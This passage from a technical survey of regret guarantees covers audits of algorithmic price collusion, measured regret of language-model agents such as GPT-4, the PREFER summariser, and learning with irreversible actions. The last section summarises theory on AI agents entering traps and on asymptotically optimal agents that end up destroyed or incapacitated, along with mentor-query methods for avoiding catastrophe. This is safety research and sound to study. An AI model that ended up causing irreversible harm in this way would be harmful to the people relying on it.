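The refinement also helps when a company has recorded its prices but not the probabilities behind them. If the algorithm changes those probabilities slowly, as Hedge does with a small learning rate, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appeared in nearby rounds. No test yet exists for whether an algorithm changes them slowly enough.

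### Why low ordinary regret is not enough

Ordinary regret would be simpler to explain to a court, but sellers can keep it low while charging too much. In the 2024 paper's example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Buyers' values for the two products are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose seller 2 always charges 0.66, and seller 1 can tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less. Seller 1 charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

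Seller 1 then earns about 0.178 a round. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so seller 1 has no ordinary regret. Seller 1's discount for the poorer buyers makes up for what it loses by not undercutting seller 2. Calibrated regret is measured separately for each of the two prices, and replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have added 0.013 a round.

This example depends on private information about buyers, and seller 2 isn't trying to keep its regret low. The 2025 paper removes both features. In its market, two sellers with no costs each choose a price of 1, 2 or 3, and every buyer buys from one of them. The table shows average profits, with seller 1's first, and omits a tiny tie-breaking adjustment.

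| | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| Seller 1 charges 2 | 0.77, 0.615 | 1.23, 0.77 | 1.70, 0.45 |
| Seller 1 charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.23 | 1.845, 1.155 |

In the competitive outcome, both sellers charge 2. Suppose instead that seller 1 charges 1 for 10,000 rounds and then 3 for 11,000, while seller 2 uses a mean-based learner such as Hedge, which favours the price with the highest total profit so far.

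In the first phase, seller 2 settles on price 1, which the tie-breaking adjustment makes slightly better than price 3. When seller 1 raises its price, price 3 soon overtakes price 1 in seller 2's totals. Seller 2's best reply is now price 2, which earns 1.23 a round compared with 1.155 for price 3. But price 2 starts the second phase 850 behind price 3 and gains 0.075 a round on it, so it would need about 11,333 rounds to catch up, and the phase ends after 11,000. The totals below ignore short delays in learning.

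| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual profit | 26,445 | 16,555 |
| Always charging 1 | 15,738 | 12,595 |
| Always charging 2 | 26,400 | 16,530 |
| Always charging 3 | 26,445 | 16,555 |
| Profit if both had charged 2 | 25,830 | 16,170 |

The first four rows show that neither seller has any ordinary regret, and the last row shows that both earn more than they would under competition. Both do have calibrated regret, since seller 1 would have gained 1,550 by replacing 1 with 2, and seller 2 would have gained 825 by replacing 3 with 2.

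Over the whole period, buyers pay 43,000, only 2.4% more than the competitive 42,000, because the cheap phase offsets most of the expensive one. Still, both sellers would pass a test of ordinary regret, although they charged 3 in more than half of the rounds. If both had vanishing calibrated regret, their average play would approach a correlated equilibrium, and no correlated equilibrium of this game pays either seller more than charging 2 does.

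### Collusion without threats

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for strategies that reward a rival for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level without any such threat, even if one seller has vanishing calibrated regret.

In the main model, two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to produce. Prices run from $1/k$ to 1 in steps of $1/k$, with $k$ at least 20. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and the two split it equally if they tie. Buyers always purchase the same total amount, so a monopolist would charge 1, while competitive prices are at most $2/k$. One seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, may use any strategy that earns at least as much as posting uniformly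 random prices would. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that both sellers earn a constant fraction of monopoly revenue, however fine the price grid. The result extends to a smoother model in which the more expensive seller keeps some customers, if demand is sensitive enough to price.

For example, suppose the optimiser posts random prices. A learner that charges $q$ wins about $1-q$ of the rounds and earns about $q(1-q)$ a round, so its price settles near 1/2. With a fine price grid, the learner earns about 1/4 a round and the optimiser about 1/8. Buyers pay about 3/8 on average, even though the competitive price is close to zero. The optimiser's prices don't depend on what the learner does, so they cannot be a threat.

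The constants that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove are small. Their bound for the optimiser's revenue under random pricing is 6/625, or about 1% of the monopoly level, and exceeds $2/k$ only with more than 208 prices. The effect is much larger in their numerical results. For every grid they tried, up to $k=200$, the optimiser's best fixed distribution of prices gave an average price of about $2(k-1)/(ek)$, which approaches $2/e$, or 0.74 of the monopoly price, as $k$ grows.

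This figure is easiest to derive with a continuous range of prices. Suppose the optimiser charges 1 with probability $1/e$, and otherwise draws a price between $1/e$ and 1, so that its price exceeds any $q$ in that range with probability $1/(eq)$. The learner then earns an expected $q \times 1/(eq) = 1/e$ from every price in the range. With a slight adjustment to this distribution, the optimiser can make a price just under 1 the most profitable for the learner. The learner then sells at nearly 1 whenever the optimiser charges 1, and the optimiser makes all the other sales at lower prices. Each earns about $1/e$ a round, so buyers pay about $2/e$ on average.

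If the learner has vanishing swap regret, neither seller can gain noticeably by changing its algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to cover strategies without threats.

Hartline and colleagues (2025) reply that the audit would catch the optimiser. In the continuous example, the learner charges nearly 1 in almost every round. The optimiser would have earned almost 1 a round on the same record, instead of 0.37, by charging slightly less than the learner every time. Its regret is therefore about 0.63, which would fail even a test of ordinary regret.

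This reply works if the regulator audits every seller. A single seller's certificate is much weaker, because the learner in this example passes the audit while charging close to the monopoly price. The audit would also penalise the optimiser for what is, in a sense, good business. If the optimiser had undercut the learner in every round, the learner would have lowered its prices too. The optimiser's policy regret, which accounts for such reactions, is close to zero. The 2024 paper accepts this consequence and describes algorithms that minimise policy regret as problematic for pricing.

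### When both sellers are mean-based

High prices in these examples depend on one seller departing from ordinary learning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers in the simple duopoly use mean-based no-regret algorithms, prices eventually become competitive. The highest price is never a best reply, so its total profit falls behind that of other prices and both algorithms stop choosing it. The next highest price then becomes a poor choice for the same reason, and so on down to the competitive level. For $k$ prices, the bound on how long this takes contains a factor of $k^{3k}$, about $10^{78}$ when $k = 20$, which is too large to be a useful estimate.

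Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, obtain a similar result for three demand models when sellers are alike. Mean-based sellers converge to equilibrium prices or close to them. In their experiments, most other bandit algorithms did too. The exceptions were Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of each action's long-term value, and sellers that all used the same version of UCB. UCB picks the price with the highest optimistic estimate and involves no randomness, so identical copies can change prices in step and never observe the gain from undercutting each other. Prices fell to the competitive level when UCB competed with a different algorithm, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers.

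These results make a general ban on pricing algorithms look excessive, at least for sellers that choose their software independently. The audit is still useful, because a regulator rarely knows which algorithm a company uses or whether its rivals run the same one.

### Appearing to have higher costs

An auditor who doesn't know a seller's costs can mistake a collusive price for a competitive one. A seller with high costs loses less profit when a customer doesn't buy, so its best price is higher. Because the audit uses the lowest regret found across all plausible costs, a seller that charges a collusive price may look like one with high costs.

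Hartline and colleagues tested this in 2025 by simulating two Q-learning sellers in the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. They ran the simulation 100 times, for a million rounds each. Prices usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable equilibrium. Seller 1's estimated regret at its true cost of 0.1 was about 0.012 a round, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was only 0.003, so seller 1 passes this comparison if the regulator considers that cost plausible.

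This is because a price of 0.60 is the best reply to 0.65 for a seller with a cost of about 0.26. The software produced this result using the true cost throughout. A company could also deliberately enter a false cost, but Hartline and colleagues do not count that as algorithmic collusion.

The simulation compares the estimates directly with the threshold. Under the full pass rule, the margin of error would be about 150 for a seller that explored in 1% of a million rounds, spread evenly over the 19 prices. Since no price is above 0.95, every seller would fail, even competitive ones. The estimates can therefore be informative with far less data than the theorem needs to certify them.

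To close the loophole, the regulator has to find out what the product costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest combining two traditions in antitrust law. A per se rule, which forbids a practice without examining its effects, would require sellers to pass the audit. Under the rule of reason, a court would examine the particular market to determine the range of plausible costs. They also suggest requiring outside software vendors to record the costs their clients enter. A related weakness would remain, because a seller could still ignore information that would have led it to charge less. In the 2024 paper, Hartline and colleagues accept both weaknesses because courts already face them when people set prices.

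### Certifying one run

Hedge's guarantee covers every possible sequence of data, while the audit measures what happened in one sequence. Hartline and colleagues illustrate the difference with a seller whose software secretly tosses a coin at the start, then runs either a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues say it should pass even if the auditor has evidence of the coin toss.

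They prove that an audit of records cannot do better. Suppose one of the program's two algorithms would have a regret of 0.2 and the other none. The auditor sees a record from only one of them and cannot tell from it what the other would have done, so no estimator can recover the program's expected regret, however long the record. A pass is evidence about past prices, and using it to predict next year's prices also requires assuming that the software and the market will behave as they did before. The 2024 paper envisages sellers having to keep passing the audit, but leaves open how to run it continuously without fixing the number of rounds in advance.

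A failure is also ambiguous, because a seller with a badly designed algorithm can have high regret without colluding. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are easy to obtain, so a seller that wants to maximise profit loses little by switching to one.

### The law in 2026

The audit is still a proposal, and American enforcement has focused on the information competitors share. In the leading case, the Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software, which recommends rents to landlords, let them pool confidential data and align their rents.

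RealPage settled the Department of Justice's antitrust suit in November 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that the agreement bars the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public data to calculate rents and stop training its models on active leases. It must also remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor, according to ProPublica. The company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025).

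A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Two of the landlords in the case also settled. Greystar's settlement received final approval in March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and the court entered final judgment as to LivCor that summer (Mealey's, 2026, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*). Because the case ended in settlements, the court did not decide whether it is illegal for independent algorithms to arrive at high prices.

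A seller could comply with the settlement but fail the audit, or the reverse. Software that uses only public data could comply with the settlement and still keep rents above the competitive level. Landlords who shared confidential data could pass the audit if each then charged its own best price, because the audit is designed to allow sellers to act on correlated information, whatever its source. San Francisco banned algorithmic rent-setting altogether in 2024. Bichler and colleagues note that some states have begun to regulate pricing algorithms, especially those that competitors use jointly.

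Even if a legislature adopted the audit, high regret would show that a seller had priced non-competitively, but not that it had colluded. In the 2026 review, Hartline acknowledges that people can disagree about what counts as collusion, and describes two ways algorithms arrive at high prices. Some learn a form of tit-for-tat, which sustains cooperation between sellers. Others make statistical mistakes, which a seller can do on its own. Calibrated regret can be high in both cases, so a law that relied on it would regulate how each company sets its prices, whether or not the companies had colluded.

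## Language-model agents whose regret is measured or proved

The proof that Hedge is no-regret covers every possible sequence of losses. No such proof exists for a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which makes decisions by generating text. Researchers instead run the model on selected loss sequences and calculate its regret on each. The results are exact for those runs but don't bound the model's regret on other sequences or in later rounds. Failures are more conclusive than successes, because one sequence on which average regret never falls would refute the claim that the model is no-regret on every sequence.

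### GPT-4 as an online learner

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but also GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B. In each round, the model received the past results of every action and assigned each action a probability. Its instructions were to maximise its total reward and did not mention regret. Most runs lasted 25 rounds, with losses between 0 and 10. The losses were random draws or followed a straight line or a sine wave. The comparator was the best fixed action in hindsight.

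GPT-4's regret was often close to that of two proven no-regret algorithms, and sometimes lower. These were follow the regularised leader (FTRL), a family that includes Hedge, and follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the action with the smallest result. The weaker models did worse. When losses drifted gradually, GPT-4's dynamic regret averaged 12.6 over 25 rounds, compared with 36.6 for FTRL with periodic restarts. With abrupt reversals and bandit feedback, GPT-4 did only slightly better, at 35.9 against 36.5.

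The models also played one another in six two-player games, 20 times each, and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Their regret was usually sublinear by the team's tests, and in most games it was often lower than both algorithms' regret. This is weak evidence of good play, because low regret for every player leads only to coarse correlated equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the six games, having no regret means defecting.

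### What a short run can show

A finite run cannot establish the limit of average regret, so Park, Liu and colleagues devised two statistical tests. The first counts how often average regret falls from one round to the next. If a fall were no more likely than a rise, the probability of at least 17 falls in the 24 comparisons of a 25-round run would be below 0.032. The second test fits a curve of the form $t^\beta$ to total regret and takes $\beta < 1$ as a sign of sublinear growth. They describe the first test as weaker than a test of convergence, but more tractable.

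A learner that never changes its action can pass both tests. Suppose action A always costs 0, while action B costs 2 in the first round and 1 in every later round. A learner that always picks B has a total regret of $t+1$ after $t$ rounds, so its average regret is $1 + 1/t$, which never drops below 1. Over 25 rounds, this average falls in all 24 comparisons, so the first test gives a p-value of about 0.00000006, and the second test estimates $\beta$ at about 0.84. The first test's formula also treats the 24 comparisons as independent, although consecutive averages share almost all their data.

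Longer runs give stronger evidence. GPT-4o still passed most of the tests at 100 and 200 rounds. At 500 rounds, its estimated $\beta$ on uniformly random losses was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for FTRL. But even a 500-round run cannot rule out a later change in behaviour.

It is also hard in practice to speak of a language model's long-run regret, because the model's history has to fit in a prompt of limited length. In a long enough run somebody has to shorten the history, and that changes the agent. For the 500-round runs, the team replaced the full record with each action's total loss. In one sequence, the losses alternated for the first 100 or 200 rounds and then stayed high for one action. On that sequence, GPT-4 had negative regret when given the full record, but far more regret than either algorithm when given only the totals.

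In short runs, measured regret can be more informative than a proved bound. For two actions with losses up to 10, Hedge's regret bound after 25 rounds is 3.3 per round, which rules out little. Measured regret is usually much lower, but the measurement applies only to the sequences tested.

### Where GPT-4 failed

Follow-the-leader does badly on a loss sequence that alternates exactly between two actions, but GPT-4 followed the pattern and did well. Park, Liu and colleagues then made the pattern noisier by varying the bad action's loss between 9 and 10 and gradually lowering the good action's loss. They also built an adaptive sequence that assigns a loss of 10 to whichever action the model gives the higher probability and 0 to the other. On both sequences, over 20 runs, neither test rejected the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew linearly.

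In each round, the adaptive sequence gives a loss of 10 to the action the model favours and 0 to the other, so the better action averages a loss of at most 5. Hedge keeps its probabilities close to even and loses only slightly more than 5 a round. A model that always puts 90% on its favourite loses 9 a round, so its regret is at least 4 a round. Hedge's proof covers this sequence in advance, but GPT-4's good record on random losses did not show how it would perform here.

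Park, Liu and colleagues also offer a hypothetical explanation for the successes. Suppose the training text describes many decisions, each with noisy observations of the true losses followed by the best action. To predict that action, a model has to estimate from the observations how likely each action is to be the best. If the noise and the spread of true losses are both Gaussian, choosing actions with those probabilities is equivalent to adding random noise to each action's total loss and choosing the smallest, which is the algorithm called follow the perturbed leader. A sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum on such text would therefore be no-regret on arbitrary losses.

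The theorem is about an idealised model, and the team acknowledges that its assumptions may not hold for GPT-4. When they fitted this decision rule to GPT-4's choices, it predicted them well in the ordinary tests but not on the two sequences where GPT-4 failed.

### Training a model on its own regret

To fix these failures, Park, Liu and colleagues proposed regret-loss, a training objective that needs no labels for the correct action. The highest regret over all loss sequences is the ideal quantity to minimise but is too hard to compute, so regret-loss uses a random batch of sequences and gives more weight to those with higher regret. As the batch size and the weighting grow without limit, the objective approaches the worst case. Small Transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) trained this way did about as well as FTRL on both sequences where GPT-4 had failed.

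A regret guarantee can be proved when the network is simple enough to identify with a known algorithm. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies one attention layer, the component that lets a Transformer combine earlier inputs. With the parameters identified in the paper, the layer gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{-\kappa L}$, where $L$ is the action's total loss so far. This is Hedge, with $\kappa$ controlling the learning rate, so Hedge's regret guarantee applies to the layer on all bounded loss sequences, even though the training losses were random Gaussian draws. A second design, trained on swap regret, likewise reproduces Blum and Mansour's construction.

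The theorem shows that these parameters are a stationary point of the training objective, where its slope is zero, but not that they are the best parameters or that training will find them. In three training runs from random starting points, with three actions and 20 rounds, the layer came close to Hedge. On average, 2.7% of its probability would have to move to match the nearest version of Hedge.

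The right $\kappa$ also depends on the number of rounds, and it must shrink as that number grows to support a no-regret claim. If a layer instead keeps the value fitted in those runs, 0.446, indefinitely while two actions take turns losing 1 and 0 and the third always loses 1, its average regret settles at about 0.055 per round.

Park and Ozdaglar also trained Transformers with two and four layers. After 20 rounds, their regrets were 4.38 and 4.32 respectively, compared with 7.02 for choosing every action with equal probability in each round. No theorem shows that these deeper networks implement Hedge, so the figures are only measurements. It is still unknown whether the result extends to full language models.

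### Newer language models

In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) train language models to reduce their regret. Their method generates several attempts at each decision problem, keeps those with the lowest regret, trains the model to imitate them and repeats. Because the model sees only past results when it chooses, it can at most learn to predict from them which action will turn out best, not to reproduce lucky guesses. The team proves that training a simplified attention layer to imitate the best action in hindsight leads to follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL).

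They trained Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, on 25-round problems with three actions and tested it over 50 rounds. They again measured regret against the best fixed action. Each cell below gives the average regret over the test runs, then the highest.

| Losses | FTRL | Gemma before training | Gemma after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 27.99 / 49.70 | 20.62 / 137.19 | 20.45 / 93.08 |
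| Uniform | 38.90 / 55.04 | 28.47 / 227.48 | 12.05 / 122.45 |
| Sine wave | 12.32 / 54.33 | 18.00 / 186.81 | 13.28 / 139.79 |

The trained Gemma model had lower average regret than FTRL on two of the three kinds of loss, but the regret in its worst run was about 2 to 2.5 times FTRL's on all three. An operator who cares about typical runs might choose Gemma, while one who needs a guarantee would choose FTRL.

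Bandit feedback is harder because the model has to try actions to learn about them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) finds that language models settle on an action too early and sometimes fail to act on what they know, and that reinforcement learning reduces both problems. In their bandit experiments, Park, Chen and colleagues measured regret against the action with the highest mean reward. Qwen3-8B's highest regret over 100 rounds was 228 before training and 187 after, compared with 55 for the classical algorithm UCB. The evidence of an improvement is weak, because a comparison of final regrets before and after training gave a p-value of 0.28. Larger models also do not reliably have lower regret. In *TextBandit* (2025), where models received feedback only in words, Qwen3-4B's regret fell quickly while that of the larger Qwen3-8B stayed high.

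*Semantic Bandits* (2026) shows that regret also depends on whether the options have helpful or misleading names. With three options, Qwen3-32B had a normalised regret of 0.00 after nine turns when the names were helpful and 0.79 when they were misleading. It tried only one option in the helpful case, so its perfect score came from the name rather than from learning. In a version about clothing with misleading names, OLMo-3.1-32B also never tried a second option and had a regret of 1.00. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was less affected with three options, where misleading names raised its regret from 0.13 to 0.27, but with five options they raised it from 0.09 to 0.60.

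Changing the names in a problem would not change Hedge's behavior, because the algorithm uses only the numbers. For a language model, a claim about "all sequences" must also cover all descriptions of the problem, which makes it much harder to support by testing.

The 2024 results made it plausible that an unmodified model was already close to a no-regret learner. Later work suggests that this depends on the set-up. Training can bring a model closer, but nobody has proved that a full language model is a no-regret learner. The tested models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the strongest systems may not share their failures. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tries to improve exploration without training, still uses UCB and another classical method, Thompson sampling, as upper-bound references, partly because they have theoretical guarantees.

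### PREFER and its surrogate loss

A developer who wants a proof can move the learning out of the language model and into a separate algorithm. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) does this for personalised summaries of product reviews. It keeps $K$ weights that sum to 1, each estimating how much a shopper cares about one aspect of a product, such as durability or price.

1. The system selects review sentences that match the current weights and do not repeat one another.
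2. A language model, which never changes, rewrites them as a summary.
3. The shopper rates the summary between 0 and 1.
4. The system subtracts a baseline, calculated from past ratings, to get a centred rating $\tilde f_t$.
5. It multiplies the weight of each aspect $k$ by $\exp(\eta_t \tilde f_t z_{t,k})$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $z_{t,k}$ is the aspect's share of the selected sentences. It then rescales the weights, keeping each above a small minimum.

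The last step is essentially Hedge. The loss for any set of weights $v$ is

$$\ell_t(v) = -\tilde f_t \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k z_{t,k}.$$

This surrogate loss is a computable stand-in for how well the sentences match the shopper's real interests, which the system cannot observe. The loss is low when the weights emphasise the aspects that were prominent in summaries rated above the baseline.

The comparator is the shopper's true preferences, expressed as weights. If these stay fixed and the minimum weight is chosen to suit the number of rounds, Roy and colleagues prove that average surrogate regret is at most of order $(\log T)/\sqrt T$. If preferences drift, the bound grows with the total distance they move. With ten aspects, 100 ratings and the best constant learning rate, the theorem limits average regret to about 0.39, on a scale that cannot exceed 1. Regret in their simulations was much lower.

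Roy and colleagues state that their comparison with true preferences does not establish that the system recovers those preferences. Their analysis also does not establish that the system has low regret against other ways of selecting sentences, or that its summaries are optimal.

If every review gives equal space to durability and price, the surrogate loss is $-\tilde f_t/2$ whatever the weights are. A system that puts all the weight on price therefore has zero regret even if the shopper cares only about durability, and the ratings contain no information that could correct this error.

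The second item on the list would require a bound on something closer to policy regret, because different weights would have produced different sentences and ratings.

The theorem's bound applies equally to two versions of PREFER that improved by very different amounts in experiments. One always selects the highest-scoring sentences, and the other adds some randomness. With ten aspects, learning from ratings improved the match between sentences and true preferences by 0.297 in the randomised version and 0.001 in the deterministic version, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

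Roy and colleagues therefore support their claims about usefulness with separate evidence. In one study, 61 people preferred the personalised summary to a generic one in 69.9% of 259 comparisons. That study used summaries written for given scenarios, so it did not test learning from ratings. In simulations with three users, PREFER's average rating over the last 20 of 100 rounds was 0.70. When the language model Gemma-3-4B selected the sentences itself, the average was 0.47, whether or not it could see recent ratings.

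The loss can also make a certificate uninformative, even when the comparator class is as large as possible. Suppose a shopper rates every summary 0.1 and the baseline is a running average. From the second round on, the centred rating is zero, so every set of weights has zero surrogate loss. The approximation gap and the regret, measured in that loss, are then both zero, even against comparators that change every round. These figures would be the same for a shopper who rates every summary 0.9. According to Roy and colleagues, even a bound on the error in the estimated preferences would require the stronger assumptions that ratings reflect the shopper's real interests and that the selected sentences vary enough to tell different preferences apart.

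## Irreversible actions, where a vanishing average still allows catastrophe

Even a vanishing average regret is a weak guarantee for actions that can't be undone. A shopper who gets a poor summary of product reviews loses little, and the next summary can be better, but a surgical robot that makes a fatal mistake gets no second attempt on that patient.

### Accident arithmetic

Let one unit of loss be one irreparable accident. A learner whose total regret is at most $\sqrt T$ after $T$ actions counts as no-regret. Over a million actions, this bound averages 0.001 per action but totals 1,000, so it permits a thousand accidents even if the best comparator has none. Over 100 million actions, the average falls to 0.0001, but the permitted number of accidents rises to 10,000.

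If the first disaster is irreversible, the system should be judged by its chance of getting through the whole run without one. A system with a 0.999 chance of avoiding disaster at each step has a chance of only $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.005%, of avoiding it for 10,000 steps. To have a 99% chance over the same run, its risk at each step can be at most about one in a million.

With a small risk $r$ at each step, the chance of no disaster in $T$ steps is about $e^{-rT}$, so it depends on the total risk $rT$.

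| Risk per step | Total risk | Chance of no disaster, $T = 10{,}000$ | Chance of no disaster, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | below $10^{-43}$ | below $10^{-434}$ |
| $1/T$ | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| $1/T^{4/3}$ | $1/T^{1/3}$ | 95% | 99% |

The risk per step tends to zero in all three rows as $T$ grows, but the total risk does so only in the last. Researchers call regret subconstant when its total tends to zero, and sublinear when its average does. Sublinear regret can be enough in low-stakes deployments, where no single mistake matters much.

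### Traps

Most no-regret algorithms cannot meet the stricter standard because they learn by trial and error. With bandit feedback, a learner has to try bad options at least occasionally to find out that they are bad. The theory allows for this by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. In the standard online model, losses are bounded and actions have no lasting effects. In reinforcement learning, actions change the state of the environment, so the theory usually assumes either that the agent can get from any state to any other or that somebody regularly resets the environment.

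*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of an irreversible action. In one world, action A earns 1 every round, while action B moves the agent permanently into a trap, a state where every action earns 0. In a second world, A and B swap roles. If the agent doesn't know which world it is in, then however it chooses its first action, in one of the two worlds it enters the trap with probability at least 1/2. Its expected loss in that world is at least about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

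Ordinary regret barely reflects this loss, because it evaluates every comparator in the trap too. Kosoy notes that some regret measures in reinforcement learning also take past errors as given, and that algorithms designed to minimise them in sufficiently general worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a related result about agents whose expected future reward approaches, in every computable world, the best achievable from their current position. Such an agent eventually either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it, unless the true world offers near-perfect rewards forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent stuck in a trap still satisfies the definition of optimality, because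 nothing better is achievable from there.

### Payoffs as chances of avoiding catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor, such as a doctor supervising a surgical robot, follows a fixed policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every input.

1. The agent sees an input $x_t$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes its situation.
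2. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, in which case it sees and takes the mentor's action.
3. The round has a payoff $\mu_t$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before.

The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, whether or not the rounds are independent. Write $m(x)$ for the mentor's action and $y_t$ for the agent's. The regret is

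$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, m(x_t)\big) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent only with the mentor's policy. They want both the agent's expected regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help to tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The agent never sees the payoffs, since in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only what the mentor did when asked, so it needs a reason to apply that advice to new inputs. The paper's assumption, local generalization, is that for some constant $L$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

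$$\big|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

With $L = 1$, borrowing the mentor's action from an input 0.001 away adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe.

### Why asking is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that these assumptions alone do not make the problem solvable. For any algorithm that queries the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, the worst-case expected regret tends to 1. So in some cases the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

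The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions has no risk, while the other has a small risk that is zero at the section's edges and highest in its middle. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

Take a million rounds with random inputs, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$. The wrong action's risk of catastrophe averages 1 in 40,000 and never exceeds 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections. It guesses in the others and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. The risks from those rounds add up to about 11, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

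With a million sections, the wrong action's risk would never exceed 1 in 2 million, and even an agent that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but slower than the number of rounds.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The construction depends on mentors whose policies can be arbitrarily complicated. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm for two actions works as follows.

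1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each one equal weight.
2. In each round, with a small probability $p$, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. Then pick a policy that fits the answer as well as possible. In all other rounds, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights.
3. Look up the action that this policy proposes. Among the stored inputs for which the mentor took that same action, find the one nearest to the current input.
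4. If it is farther away than a set threshold, or there is none, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it with the input.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

Step 2 is a version of Hedge that updates only after asking the mentor. It limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy but not how much harm each departure does. The familiarity check in steps 3 and 4 limits that harm, because an action that the mentor took in a very similar situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's action in this one. The total regret is at most the number of departures times the harm per departure.

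Ignoring constants and logarithms, the recommended settings for one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds put the threshold at 0.0001. The agent then makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total regret of 0.01. It asks roughly 100,000 questions to keep the weights accurate and up to 10,000 about unfamiliar inputs. For $n$-dimensional inputs and $T$ rounds, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

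$T$ is the planned length of the run, and a designer who plans a longer run sets a lower threshold from the start. The total can therefore be smaller for a longer run, even though mistakes only add to it within each run.

The bound worsens quickly as the input dimension grows. With ten-dimensional inputs, the same calculation for a million rounds gives a regret of 0.52, with the agent asking in 72% of rounds. The full regret bound also contains a factor of $\log T$, about 14 here. Even if every other constant were 1, this factor would raise the one-dimensional figure to 0.14 and the ten-dimensional figure above 1, where the bound rules nothing out.

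### Conditions on the mentor's policy

The theorem holds under either of two conditions that also make ordinary online learning possible. One is that the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an environment can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right. For a class of 1,000 policies, this dimension is at most 9, because a learner that follows the majority of the policies not yet ruled out eliminates at least half of them with each mistake.

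Some simple infinite classes fail this condition. One example is the class of rules of the form "operate if the reading is above a cutoff", for readings between 0 and 1. The environment can forever present the midpoint of the range where the cutoff might still lie and make the learner's prediction wrong, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

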